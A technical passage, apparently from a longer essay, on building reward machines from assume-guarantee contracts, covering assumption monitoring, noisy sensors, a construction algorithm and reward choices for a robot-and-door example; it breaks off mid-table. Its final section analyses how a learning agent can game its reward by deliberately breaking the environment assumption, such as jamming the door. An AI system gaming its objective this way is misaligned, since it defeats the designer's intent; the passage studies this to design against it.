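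This is often too late for assigning blame. If the robot hits the door while a request is waiting, the value becomes 0, but if the door then stays shut until the end, the final value is 1. Storing the first value would blame the robot for a hit that happened after the door had stopped working, because the monitor could not yet detect the failure. The result also depends on when the episode ends. If a time limit stops the run one step before the door would have opened, the final check counts the assumption as violated.

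Knowledge of the environment sometimes allows an earlier verdict. Classical runtime verification assumes that any label can follow any other, but Bollig also defines verdicts relative to a model of the system, which consider only the continuations the system can produce. If the designer knows that the door never opens after its red fault light comes on, and the light comes on before the door has opened, then "the door eventually opens" can be judged false immediately. That verdict could be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

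### Adding a deadline

Without such a model, the designer usually adds a deadline, replacing "every request is eventually answered" with "the door is open at one of the k steps after each request". This is a safety property, because k steps with the door shut after a request violate it. The original door contract is the case k = 1.

The DFA has to count how long the oldest request has been waiting. It doesn't have to track the others, because one opening answers all waiting requests. It therefore has k + 2 states: one for no waiting request, k for the possible ages, and one for a broken assumption. A learner on the product has to learn values for each of these states. For k = 20, there are 22 assumption states, compared with two in the version without a deadline.

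The deadline also weakens the contract by strengthening its assumption. A door that always responds, but sometimes takes k + 1 steps, is no longer a valid environment. Once the door misses the deadline, the robot no longer has to deliver, even if it easily could.

A short deadline produces many such cases, and a long one delays the report of a real fault. Suppose a working door has a 30% chance of being open at each step after a request, independently of the other steps. It misses a five-step deadline on 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of requests, and a 20-step deadline on about 0.08%. But with the 20-step deadline, a door that has failed completely goes unreported for 20 steps. During that time the robot is still bound by its guarantee, and a hit still counts against the robot.

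The monitor cannot predict a failure, whatever deadline is chosen. In *AsmetaComp*, Bonfanti, Gargantini and colleagues describe a tool that checks contracts while it simulates connected components. In their case study of a pill dispenser, one check is that the compartments contain only prescribed drugs. They note that such checks find a violation only after it has happened, and that checking individual runs cannot show that no violation will ever occur.

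### Seeing the environment through other software

So far the monitor has read the true labels. In practice, a component often gets information about its environment only through other software, which can hide part of what the assumption describes. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studies programs that read their input through a library whose code cannot be changed. The monitor is added to the program, so it reads only the values the library returns.

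They distinguish the contract assumption, which describes the real input, from the internal assumption, which describes the returned values. Their example is a program that computes the distance travelled from GPS data. The contract assumption is that timestamps never decrease and that each point is on its own line, with a timestamp, a latitude between −90 and 90, and a longitude between −180 and 180.

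They build the monitor in three steps:

1. A static analysis follows the program's control flow and replaces each call to the input library with a transition for each value the call returns, such as "an integer" or "a decimal number". This gives the skeleton of a state machine.
2. An engineer adds the conditions on the values, such as the range of the latitude, and variables to store earlier values for comparison. This step is largely manual, because the code does not contain all the conditions.
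3. For verification only, they add the library's effects to the machine. If a call skips line breaks, for example, they add loops that accept line breaks at those points.

The monitor must meet two requirements. First, every sequence of values that the program's code can read must be a trace of the monitor's machine. Second, once the library's effects are included, the machine must accept every input that satisfies the contract assumption. The second requirement is checked by language inclusion, which tests whether one automaton accepts everything that the other accepts. If the check succeeds, a valid input never causes an alarm.

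The check does not show that every invalid input causes one. Sokolsky and colleagues demonstrate this with two versions of the calculator, which lead to the same monitor. One version reads a number at a time and ignores line breaks. The other reads a line at a time, takes the first three numbers and ignores the rest. They consider two changes to the input:

| Change to the input | Reads number by number | Reads line by line |
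|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds an altitude to each point | The values shift out of place, and the monitor probably raises repeated alarms | The program ignores the altitude and works correctly |
| The line breaks disappear | The program works correctly | The program reads only the first point, and its result is wrong without any alarm |

The last case is the dangerous one because the input violates the assumption and the result is wrong, but the monitor reports nothing. A stronger input format, such as one that ends with the number of points, could fix this. More generally, an engineer could compute which violations a monitor misses by comparing the languages of the two machines. Sokolsky and colleagues think it is harder to determine which missed violations do harm. Their only evidence is this small worked example, and they give no measurements of how often monitors miss violations in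 real programs.

For the robot, the labelling function L has the same role as the library. If the door's sensor takes one reading per step, the door may open and close between two readings, and the monitor will then report a broken assumption although the door did what the designer wanted. If the sensor detects only that the door is unlocked, a jammed door can count as open, and the monitor will miss the broken assumption. The inclusion check would reveal the first problem but not the second.

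### Misread labels

Even a sensor suited to the assumption can occasionally make mistakes. Mistakes in detecting a broken assumption matter more than mistakes in detecting most other events, because the monitor never leaves the broken state.

Take the warehouse assumption that nobody enters the aisle, □¬person. A single label containing "person" breaks it permanently. If the detector wrongly reports a person on 1% of steps, independently from step to step, the chance of at least one false report in a run of 100 steps is

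1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So in about 63% of runs with an empty aisle, the monitor would wrongly report that the assumption had failed, and any reward that depends on this verdict would be wrong from then on. The door contract produces fewer false alarms because the monitor checks the door only after a request. With five requests in a run, the same error rate gives a false alarm in about 5% of runs.

The designer could require two consecutive reports before the assumption counts as broken. If errors are independent, this reduces the share of runs with a false alarm in the aisle from 63% to about 1%. The monitor then reports real intrusions a step later and misses people who cross the aisle in a single step. Errors are not independent if the detector mistakes a particular shelf for a person, because it will repeat the error for as long as the shelf is in view. A second report from the same position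 then adds little evidence.

How much to trust a single report depends on how rare the event is. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid with 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The robot's sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. By Bayes' rule, when the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there really is coffee is

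(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

The same applies to a reliable door. If it fails to open on one request in 100 and the sensor is right 99% of the time, a reading of "shut" after a request is as likely to be a sensor error as a real failure.

### Keeping a belief over machine states

Parac and colleagues avoid committing to one reading. Their method, Prob-IRM, keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each state of the reward machine. After each step it computes the probability P(ℓ) of every possible label ℓ from the sensor readings, and updates the belief:

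b′(u′) = Σ P(ℓ) b(u), summed over all u and ℓ with δᵤ(u, ℓ) = u′

The policy receives the belief and the environment state. The reward is averaged over the possible transitions, weighted by their probabilities. In their tasks the reward is 1 for success and −1 for unrecoverable failure, so the reward for a step is the increase in the belief that the task has succeeded, minus the increase in the belief that it has failed.

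Prob-IRM also learns the machine. It samples several possible label traces from each noisy trace and searches for a small machine that agrees with most of them. A designer who starts from a contract already has the formula, so they need only the belief.

They tested the method on three tasks in a grid-world office and three in a continuous world of moving balls, with noise on the sensor for the first event that each task requires. The noise levels are given as posterior probabilities, so at a "confidence" of 0.8, a detected event is real 80% of the time. This noise is milder than it sounds, because with two coffee machines in 108 cells, a sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time to reach 0.8.

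At confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, Prob-IRM did about as well as a hand-written reward machine on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, visiting four places in order, its performance fell at 0.8 because of one difficult set of maps. A method that treated every label as correct did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with noise, and it failed to converge on the four-place task under noise.

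At a confidence of 0.8, the agents did well on sequences of up to three places, but their performance began to decline at four and dropped sharply at five, because a trace without errors becomes exponentially less likely as the sequence grows.

Parac and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of counting an event as real when its probability exceeds a threshold. At a confidence of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent could not learn a reward machine.

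A belief helps with a broken assumption, but a state that the machine never leaves is still a problem. Suppose the door fails one request in 100, the sensor is right 99% of the time, and the first reading after a request is "shut". The belief in a× rises to 0.5. If the next request also gives "shut", it rises to 0.75. If the door instead opens on every later request, the belief stays just above 0.5, because the update can move probability into a× but never out of it. Parac and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made all the relevant sensors noisy. Small probabilities of having finished the task added up over an episode and could end it early. The learned machine outperformed the hand-written one because these probabilities added up more slowly in it.

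The update also treats each reading as new evidence. In the coffee example, a robot that stays beside the supposed machine for two more steps and gets the same reading each time raises its belief from 0.65 to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues found that this had little practical effect in their experiments. However, a persistent sensor fault could make the monitor almost certain that an assumption was broken when it was not. Parac and colleagues cite earlier work that corrects for this overcounting with a recurrent neural network, but training the network requires true labels.

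Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person is supervising it. It uses this information to detect when its reward machine is wrong. A real robot usually gets no such confirmation that an assumption has been broken. A simulator can provide it, because it stores the door's true position. The designer can then calculate training rewards from the true labels while the policy receives only the noisy readings it will have when deployed.

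## Building the reward machine from the contract

The automata for A and G give verdicts, but a learner needs a numeric reward after every step. The most direct way to get one is to write the contract as the single formula A → G, compile it to a DFA, and give a reward for reaching an accepting state, as Camacho and colleagues do for LTLf formulas in general. This produces a bad reward for the door contract, and the reason it fails explains most of the construction below.

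### Why one formula is not enough

A delivery with no earlier hit permanently satisfies A → G. A door that stays shut after a request also permanently satisfies it, because A is then permanently false. The smallest DFA for the formula uses one state for both cases, since no later label can change either outcome. A reward machine built from that DFA therefore gives the same reward when the door fails to open as when the parcel is delivered.

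A → G also holds if the door fails after the robot hits it, so no prefix can permanently violate the implication. The machine therefore cannot signal the robot's failure until the run ends, and a robot that has already hit the door can still collect the full reward by making requests until the door fails to meet one.

Alternatively, the designer can give A and G separate rewards and add them up. In *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020) assign a number to each of a formula's four possible verdicts and give the agent the number for the current verdict at every step, which they call a monitoring reward. In one of their examples, a gridworld with a cliff, the formula is (¬cliff) until goal. The agent receives −1 per step before reaching the goal, 1 for reaching it and −100 for falling off. The robot's guarantee has the same form, with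 "hit" for "cliff" and "del" for "goal", so this example already provides a reward for G alone.

Adding a reward for A does not turn this into a reward for the contract. Let R_A depend on the state of A's automaton and R_G on the state of G's. Then

[R_A(a₀) + R_G(g×)] − [R_A(a₀) + R_G(g₀)] = [R_A(a×) + R_G(g×)] − [R_A(a×) + R_G(g₀)]

because both sides equal R_G(g×) − R_G(g₀). The left side is the change in reward when the robot hits the door while the assumption is intact, and the right side is the change when it hits a door that has already failed. Under the "as long as" reading, only the first should cost the robot anything. No choice of numbers achieves this, so the reward has to depend on the two verdicts together.

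### The algorithm

We found no published paper that covers the whole translation from an LTLf contract to a reward machine with a separate verdict for a broken assumption. We assembled the following procedure from published parts.

1. List the propositions and note who controls each one: the component, the environment or both. Check that the component cannot make A false by its own choices.
2. Compile A and G to DFAs over the same alphabet, 2^AP, and keep their trap states.
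3. Take the product of the two DFAs. Its states are pairs (a, g), and a label ℓ leads from (a, g) to (δ_A(a, ℓ), δ_G(g, ℓ)).
4. Mark each pair with the verdict on A in state a and the verdict on G in state g.
5. Merge the settled pairs into three terminal states. A pair goes to b ("assumption broken") if A is permanently violated. Otherwise it goes to f ("guarantee broken") if G is permanently violated, and to d ("guarantee met") if G is permanently satisfied. All other pairs stay open.
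6. Choose a rule for a step that breaks A and G together. For the "as long as" reading, leave the resulting pair in b. For the strict form, move it to f.
7. Attach rewards: 1 for entering d, 0 for entering f, r_E for entering b and 0 for every other step. If a run can end in an open pair, add an end payment, which is r_E if the finished trace violates A, 0 if it satisfies A but not G, and 1 if it satisfies both.
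8. Add a second output, the break signal, which is 1 on a transition that breaks A and 0 on every other transition.

The check in step 1 can use A's DFA. From every state except the trap, and for every choice of the component's own propositions, the environment must have some choice that avoids the trap. The door contract passes because opening the door never violates A.

Step 5 checks A before G, as Xiao and colleagues do in their contract value. Unlike their value, the machine cannot later change from "fail" to "idle", because no transition leaves f. For the same reason, the machine reaches a pair with both A and G broken only if a single step of the run breaks both, so the rule in step 6 affects only those runs.

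The merging in step 5 is correct only for "as long as" and the strict form. Under the implication reading, a hit does not determine whether the contract is satisfied while the door can still fail. The same is true of a delivery under the conjunction reading.

*Contract Automata* (Weigl, Bachmeier and colleagues, 2024) provides a precedent for not holding the component responsible when it and its environment fail at once. It describes a system by an automaton whose edges each carry an assumption and a guarantee. One example is a counter that may only rise until it reaches 128, then may only fall until it reaches −128, and must stand still whenever its "enabled" input is off. The paper defines correctness by a game in which, each round, the environment chooses an input and the system responds. If no edge's assumption holds, the system wins at once, whatever its output. The rules check the guarantees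 only if some assumption holds. A round in which both sides fail therefore goes to the system, which is the "as long as" rule in step 6. But these automata have no accepting states, so they cannot express a duty such as "eventually deliver", and they are meant for verifying programs, with no rewards.

Step 7 needs a reward machine format that allows three terminal states. The reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues have a set of terminal states, as do those in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), so b, f and d fit. Parac and colleagues define a reward machine with exactly one accepting and one rejecting state. In that format, the designer would have to count a broken assumption as either a success or a failure. The next section discusses how to set r_E, based on the incentives it creates.

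The end-of-run reward in step 7 depends on when the run stops, so the environment state must include the time remaining. Otherwise the same pair of environment state and machine state could receive different rewards, and the product would no longer be an MDP.

The break signal is separate from the reward because r_E may equal one of the other rewards. If r_E = 0, for example, entering b and entering f give the same reward. A program that minimises the machine by comparing only rewards would merge the two states and lose the distinction between a door fault and a robot error. Counting the signal as part of the output keeps the states separate.

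The two verdicts in step 4 can also fail to reveal a conflict between A and G. Suppose the assumption is that nobody enters the aisle and the guarantee is that the robot eventually hands its parcel to someone in the aisle. Both formulas are open at the start because each can come true by itself, but no run satisfies both. The designer can detect this by searching the product for a path from the initial pair to a pair in which both DFAs accept. If no such path exists, the component can never meet its guarantee in a valid environment, so training it would be pointless.

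### The machine for the robot and the door

Step 1 needs only one addition to the earlier account of who controls what: "del" is the robot's act, although the door may have to let the robot through first. The automata for A and G have three states each, so their product has nine. Steps 5 and 6 reduce the nine to five, which this grid shows for the "as long as" reading:

| | g₀: no delivery or hit yet | g✓: delivery first | g×: hit first |
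|---|---|---|---|
| a₀: no request waiting | u₀ | d | f |
| a₁: request waiting | u₁ | d | f |
| a×: door failed | b | b | b |

The machine starts in u₀, "no request pending". From u₀ and from u₁, "request pending", it moves as follows:

| State | Condition on the label | Next state | Reward | Break signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | del | d | 1 | 0 |
| u₀ | hit, no del | f | 0 | 0 |
| u₀ | req, no hit, no del | u₁ | 0 | 0 |
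| u₀ | no req, no hit, no del | u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ | no open | b | r_E | 1 |
| u₁ | open, del | d | 1 | 0 |
| u₁ | open, hit, no del | f | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ | open, req, no hit, no del | u₁ | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ | open, no req, no hit, no del | u₀ | 0 | 0 |

Four propositions give 16 labels, and the nine rows cover all 32 combinations of an open state and a label. This machine needs no end-of-run reward because a run that stops in u₀ or u₁ satisfies A but contains no delivery, so it counts as a failure and receives 0.

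Three short traces reach the three endings:

| Trace | States | Rewards | Break signal | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {req}, {open}, {del} | u₀ → u₁ → u₀ → d | 0, 0, 1 | stays 0 | γ² |
| ∅, {hit}, {req}, ∅ | u₀ → u₀ → f | 0, 0 | stays 0 | 0 |
| {req}, {hit} | u₀ → u₁ → b | 0, r_E | 1 at step 2 | γ r_E |

In the second trace, the episode ends at the hit, so the machine never reads the last two labels and the door's later failure cannot excuse the robot. The run {req}, ∅, {hit} ends in b after two steps, before the robot reaches the door.

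For the strict form, the designer changes only two of the 32 entries. From u₁, the labels {hit} and {req, hit} now lead to f with a reward of 0. The break signal on these transitions is still 1 because the door did fail, so an operator is still notified of the fault even though the run counts against the robot.

This small change matters a great deal if the robot can strike only a closed door. The label in the seventh row, with both "open" and "hit", then never occurs, so under "as long as" the machine cannot move from u₁ to f in a single step. A robot that makes a request before every approach can drive at the door without looking, and the worst outcome is a reward of r_E.

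In another corner case, the robot delivers the parcel at the same step the door fails, perhaps through a side hatch. The table sends the robot to b, so it receives r_E even though it delivered the parcel. Every reading except conjunction accepts this run, and the designer could just as well send the robot to d with the break signal set to 1. The robot would then be rewarded for its delivery, and the operator would still learn of the fault.

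The learner's table only doubles in size, because the terminal states need no Q-values. Counterfactual experience takes more care here than it did in the corridor. Suppose the robot waits at a closed door without having asked it to open. The label is ∅ and the machine stays in u₀. The algorithm also updates the value of waiting in u₁, where the label ∅ breaks the assumption, and records a reward of r_E, even though the door would probably have opened if the robot had asked.

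The environment state s must therefore record whether a request is waiting, just as it would have to record a load that made the robot slip. The machine is then never in u₁ when s has no request waiting, so the extra update for that combination is harmless but useless. In this contract, the machine's memory duplicates information already in s, and the machine adds only the rewards and verdicts. Counterfactual experience helps more when the contract depends on events that have no further effect on the environment.

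### What is correct by construction

The terminal state always matches the verdict under the chosen reading. To state this exactly, let t_A be the first step at which A is permanently violated, t_G the first step at which G is permanently violated, and t_S the first step at which G is permanently satisfied. Each is ∞ if there is no such step, and t_G and t_S cannot both be finite. Under the "as long as" rule, after n steps the machine is in

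- b if t_A ≤ n, t_A ≤ t_G and t_A ≤ t_S;
- f if t_G ≤ n and t_G < t_A;
- d if t_S ≤ n and t_S < t_A;
- and otherwise in the open pair that the two DFAs have reached.

The proof is by induction on n. Before the first step, the machine is in the initial pair. This pair is open unless A or G was settled before the run began, in which case the agent has nothing to learn.

Suppose the claim holds after n steps. If the machine is in a terminal state, it stays there, and the condition for that state stays true because it depends only on which event came first. If the machine is in an open pair, none of the three events has happened yet, and the next label takes the product to the pair that the DFAs reach on the longer trace. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues proved that the colours of the DFA states give the correct verdicts. The new pair therefore shows A as permanently violated exactly when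 t_A = n + 1, and likewise for t_G and t_S. Steps 5 and 6 of the algorithm then send the pair to the terminal state whose condition has just become true, or leave it open if none has.

Therefore, "as long as" rejects every run that ends in f, because G broke while A was intact. It accepts every run that ends in b, where G did not break before A, and every run that ends in d, where G is true. A run that ends in an open pair fails exactly when the finished trace satisfies A but not G. The same argument works for the strict form, except that a tie between t_A and t_G goes to f.

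In *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi prove a closely related theorem by a similar induction. They combine a reward machine with a second machine, the clock, and the reward machine reads the label only at steps when the clock ticks. At other steps, it stays in its current state and the reward is 0. The clock selects the relevant time steps, such as every second one, so that the reward machine does not have to keep track of the others.

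Their construction can also enforce a contract if the clock is built from A and the reward machine from G. The clock ticks at every step that leaves A intact. When a step breaks A, the clock stops permanently, so the machine for G never reads the label of that step or any later one. This is the "as long as" reading. A clock that ticks whenever A was intact before the step gives the strict form, because the machine for G then also reads the label of the step that breaks A. The combined machine gives a reward of 0 whenever the clock does not tick, so the construction lacks only r_E and the break signal.

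The result assumes that the labels are correct and applies only to single runs. A later section covers what a reward-maximising policy achieves over many runs.

### How large the machine can get

The computationally demanding step is translating LTLf formulas into DFAs, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues give a family of rewards for which no reward machine avoids this growth. In these tasks, the agent performs sequences of actions separated by a marker, and after a command it must repeat some sequence of n actions that it performed earlier. A formula whose length grows with n² can express this task.

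When the command arrives, the machine's state must record which sequences have already occurred. Two actions give 2ⁿ sequences of length n, so the machine must distinguish 2^(2ⁿ) sets of sequences. That is 256 sets for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5.

The finished machine can be much smaller than the full product. If A's automaton has p states in which A is not permanently violated, and G's has q states in which G is still open, the machine has at most pq + 3 states. For the door, p = 2 and q = 1, which gives five. If the door has k steps to answer a request, p is k + 1 and the machine has k + 4 states. A deadline of 20 steps needs 24 states, compared with 66 in the full product. De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi also find that combining two finite-state machines takes polynomial time. When they start from formulas instead, the whole procedure is doubly exponential in the worst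 case, with or without a clock.

Running many contracts in parallel requires more states. Ten copies of the door machine have 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, joint states. Minimising the combined machine may reduce this number if different histories lead to the same future rewards. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues show how large the reduction can be, using n formulas where the i-th gives a reward of 1 if proposition i is the only one true at step i. The number of states grows at least as fast as n! with one automaton per formula, but a single machine that counts steps needs only about n, because it does not have to record which formula gave the reward. For contracts, the combined machine must output every machine's break signal before it is minimised, which limits the reduction.

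The number of labels also doubles with each added proposition, so twenty propositions give more than a million labels. In practice, a designer writes conditions on the transitions, as in the table for the door, instead of listing every label.

### How published translations treat A and G

Most published translations take a formula that the agent should satisfy, with no separate input for an assumption. Camacho and colleagues accept formulas in several formal languages. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes reward machines as a normal form for rewards written in such languages, citing their work. A and G stay separate only if the designer enters them as two formulas, but their rewards are then added together, which causes the problem described earlier.

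The same is true of monitoring rewards, although their four verdicts can sometimes reveal vacuous satisfaction. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues give the example "never p or eventually q", which means that if p ever happens, q must happen too. The agent receives 1 per step while neither has happened, −1 once p has happened without q, and 10 once q has happened. Vacuous satisfaction receives a smaller reward than real satisfaction here because p could still happen, so the verdict is only "currently satisfied". In the door contract, though, the failure of the assumption is permanent, so the verdict on A → G is the same as after a delivery. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues also prove that rewarding all four verdicts requires no more states than rewarding satisfaction alone. This also applies to the contract machine because its verdicts come from the same DFA states.

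*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. If a door is 30% open, "open" has the value 0.3. The value of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the values of φ and ψ, and the value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ. The monitor keeps running minima and maxima in registers, and its number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the size of the formula. The agent gets feedback on partial progress, which can help a lot. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, average task completion was about 95% with degrees and 5% with true-or-false rewards. On most of the other eleven tasks the difference was small, and on Frozen Lake the true-or-false rewards did slightly better.

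Their input is a list of weighted formulas, with no separate assumption. Writing the contract as an implication causes the old problem in a new form, because the value of A → G is the larger of 1 − A and G. If the door opens only 30% of the way after a definite request, A has a value of at most 0.3, and the robot scores at least 0.7 without delivering anything. Under their rule for safety formulas, a violation fixes the reward at a value of zero or below for the rest of the run, so applying the rule to A would instead punish the robot for the door's failure. The learner's state, as they define it, includes the monitor's state but not its registers, so a designer who used a register to record that the assumption had been broken would have to add that register to the learner's state.

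Signal temporal logic can express real-time deadlines, such as "the door is open within 1.5 seconds of each request". *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates the logic's formulas into automata with a clock, which avoids a separate state for every possible waiting time. When a new obligation needs its own clock, the machine starts another copy of the automaton with the clock at zero. The list of copies can grow without limit, so the method caps it at N entries and treats any further copy as a failure. The method translates one formula, which the agent is supposed to satisfy. If a designer used it for the assumption about the door, exceeding the cap would produce the same result as a broken door, even if the door had answered every request on time.

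Some assumptions, such as "the lift has come as often as the robot has called it", require unbounded counting, which no finite machine can do. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) can express them because its properties can store numbers and other values. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses RML to build reward machines that may have infinitely many states. If they do, tabular Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. In the paper's main experiment, an agent reads a number N and must later visit a certain square N times. Agents with RML reward machines learned the task for every N tested, up to 10. Agents with counting reward automata failed when N was above 3, because those automata had only been written for values up to 3. For N up to 3, agents that combined counting reward automata with counterfactual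 experience learned faster than the RML agents.

RML reward machines use the four verdicts but check a single property. They end the episode in success as soon as the property is currently true. This suits tasks that finish at a definite moment, but it would not suit the door's assumption, which is currently true after the first uneventful step. Donnelly and colleagues also give an extra reward whenever the monitor changes state, to encourage progress. In the door machine, this would reward the robot for every request, since each request moves the machine from u₀ to u₁ and each answer without a new request moves it back.

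| Translation | Input | Machine | Do A and G stay separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camacho and colleagues | formulas with rewards | finite | only as two formulas whose rewards add |
| De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues | formulas with a reward for each verdict | finite, minimised | only as two formulas whose rewards add |
| Adalat and Belardinelli | formulas with degrees of truth | finite, with real-valued registers | no |
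| Bozkurt and colleagues | one real-time formula | list of automaton copies with clocks | no |
| Donnelly and colleagues | one RML property | possibly infinite | no |
| De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi | a clock and a reward machine | finite | yes, if the clock comes from A |
| Weigl and colleagues | an automaton with contracts on its edges | finite, without rewards | yes |

Most research that brings contracts into reinforcement learning has had aims other than building reward machines. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compiles safety formulas to automata with a bad state that plays the same role as a×, but uses these automata to build shields, which block unsafe actions. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps one automaton for an agent and another for its neighbour, and assigns the value 1 only when both accept. It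 therefore follows the conjunction reading and has no separate outcome for a neighbour's failure. Mallozzi's thesis, *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2021), covers contracts, reward functions and runtime monitors for learning agents, but in separate papers.

The closest work is *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026). Klukas and Neary note that, to their knowledge, earlier uses of assumptions and guarantees in reinforcement learning did not keep the full compositional structure of contract theory. They translate in the opposite direction, splitting an automaton for a whole team's task into contracts for individual agents. Each contract specifies a subtask, an automaton that tracks progress, a time limit, a required probability of success and the order in which to attempt subtasks, whereas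 the door contract has a pair of formulas.

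## What to pay the learner when the assumption fails

We still have to choose r_E, the reward that the door contract's machine gives for entering state b, where the door has failed a request. Setting r_E = 1 can teach the robot to make the door fail, although it is an obvious choice because a robot whose door fails has not violated its contract.

The problem first came up in reactive synthesis, where a program computes a strategy from a formula instead of learning it from reward. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares it to a coach who promises the team's owners that the team will win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

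For a learner, the argument goes as follows:

1. The contract counts as met when A is false.
2. The designer pays the learner for meeting the contract.
3. The learner can influence whether A is true.
4. So the learner may earn more by breaking A than by doing its task.

The first premise holds under every reading except conjunction, although "as long as" and the strict form make an exception if the guarantee G fails before the assumption A. That exception does not apply to a robot that jams the door. The robot has not hit anything when A fails, and its duty to deliver has no deadline, so it has not yet broken G.

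Bloem and colleagues have a similar example. A server must grant each request at the next step, assuming that its clients keep making requests forever but never repeat a request before a grant. If the server grants nothing after the first request, the clients will violate the assumption whether they repeat the request or stop making requests. The strict form prevents the server from meeting its contract this way, because the server misses its deadline before the clients violate anything. But if the server only has to grant each request eventually, it has no deadline to miss and can again meet its contract by granting nothing.

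A contract divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but it doesn't require all acceptable runs to earn the same reward. The door machine has a separate state b for a broken door, so the designer can choose a different reward for that case.

### How a robot can break an assumption about the door

The door contract passed the check in step 1 of the construction because the door can respond to any request by opening. But that check covers only propositions, not the physical layout. If the door swings towards the robot, the robot can make a request, park against the door and keep it shut.

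Letting A mention only propositions that the environment controls is a natural remedy, but it can fail. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in which a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only passage between the rows is in the middle column. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. The assumption is that the obstacle keeps visiting the lower left and upper right cells, so it always leaves the middle column eventually.

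This assumption mentions only the obstacle's position, and the obstacle chooses its own moves. Yet slugs, a synthesis tool, produced a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move to the upper row, drives into the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can never return to that cell, so the assumption is false and the robot meets its specification without doing its task. If the obstacle does not move at the start, the robot parks in the middle column instead.

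The obstacle controls its position, but it can only enter free cells, and the robot affects which cells are free. Similarly, the door controls "open" but cannot open if the robot is parked in its way.

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, therefore require more: a formula counts as an environment assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does. The maze assumption fails this test, since the robot can always occupy one of the obstacle's target cells. To test the door assumption, the designer can repeat the step 1 check on a model that includes the positions of the robot and the door. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition, which D'Ippolito and colleagues had proposed earlier, rather strong. It rules out the maze assumption, even though a well-behaved robot could rely on that assumption.

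Even if the robot cannot block the door, it can make a failure more likely by making more requests. If each request independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 300 requests is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The door could have opened every time, so this assumption passes the test of Aminof and colleagues.

### When breaking the assumption pays

We found no published reinforcement-learning work on how to set r_E, so the calculations here are our own. Let p_d be the probability that a run ends in a delivery and p_b the probability that it ends with a broken assumption. Without discounting, the expected reward in the door machine is

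p_d + r_E · p_b

Suppose an honest policy delivers in 90% of runs and A always holds. Its expected reward is 0.9, whatever the value of r_E. A second policy violates A by jamming the door in every run, so its expected reward is r_E. Jamming therefore earns more than the honest policy when r_E = 1 and less when r_E = 0.

These two policies break even at r_E = 0.9, so 0.85 might look safe. But a robot can decide during a run whether to jam the door. Suppose half of all runs are easy and the honest policy always delivers in them, while in the other half the battery is low and it delivers 80% of the time. That makes 90% overall. With r_E = 0.85, a robot that jams the door only when its battery is low earns

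0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925

which is more than the honest policy earns. In general, a robot that can break A at will gains by doing so in any state where r_E is higher than its expected reward from carrying on honestly. With r_E = 0.5, it should jam the door whenever its chance of delivering falls below one half. Only a payment no higher than the payment for failure, which is 0 here, removes the incentive in every state.

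Discounting makes jamming more attractive because breaking the assumption is usually quicker than delivering. With γ = 0.9, if the door fails at step 2 and a policy that doesn't jam the door delivers at step 10, the break-even reward for a failed assumption falls from 0.9 to about 0.39.

The reward can be 0 even when the door failed by itself, because it does not have to express blame. The machine's break signal already records the door's fault. The value of r_E affects which policy is best only when policies differ in how often they break A, since otherwise it adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward. Policies can differ in this way even if the robot has no influence on the fault. For example, a fast robot may deliver before a power cut that a slow robot runs into.

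Setting r_E = 0 does make the robot avoid unreliable doors. Suppose the door fails in 20% of runs and the robot delivers in 90% of the others, so it delivers in 72% of runs overall. A detour without a door succeeds in 75% of runs. With r_E = 0 the robot takes the detour. With r_E = 0.5 it uses the door, because the expected reward there rises to 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82, which exceeds the detour's 0.75. A customer who wants parcels would prefer the detour, since it delivers more often. If the simulated door fails more often than the real one, the detour could be the wrong choice, but correcting the simulator is better than raising r_E and making jamming worthwhile.

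With r_E = 0, a robot that can no longer deliver has no reason to jam the door, but no reason to leave it alone either. A slightly negative payment, such as −0.1, gives it one. Bloem and colleagues rank outcomes in the same order for components that should cooperate:

| | A violated | A satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| G violated | 0 | 0.25 |
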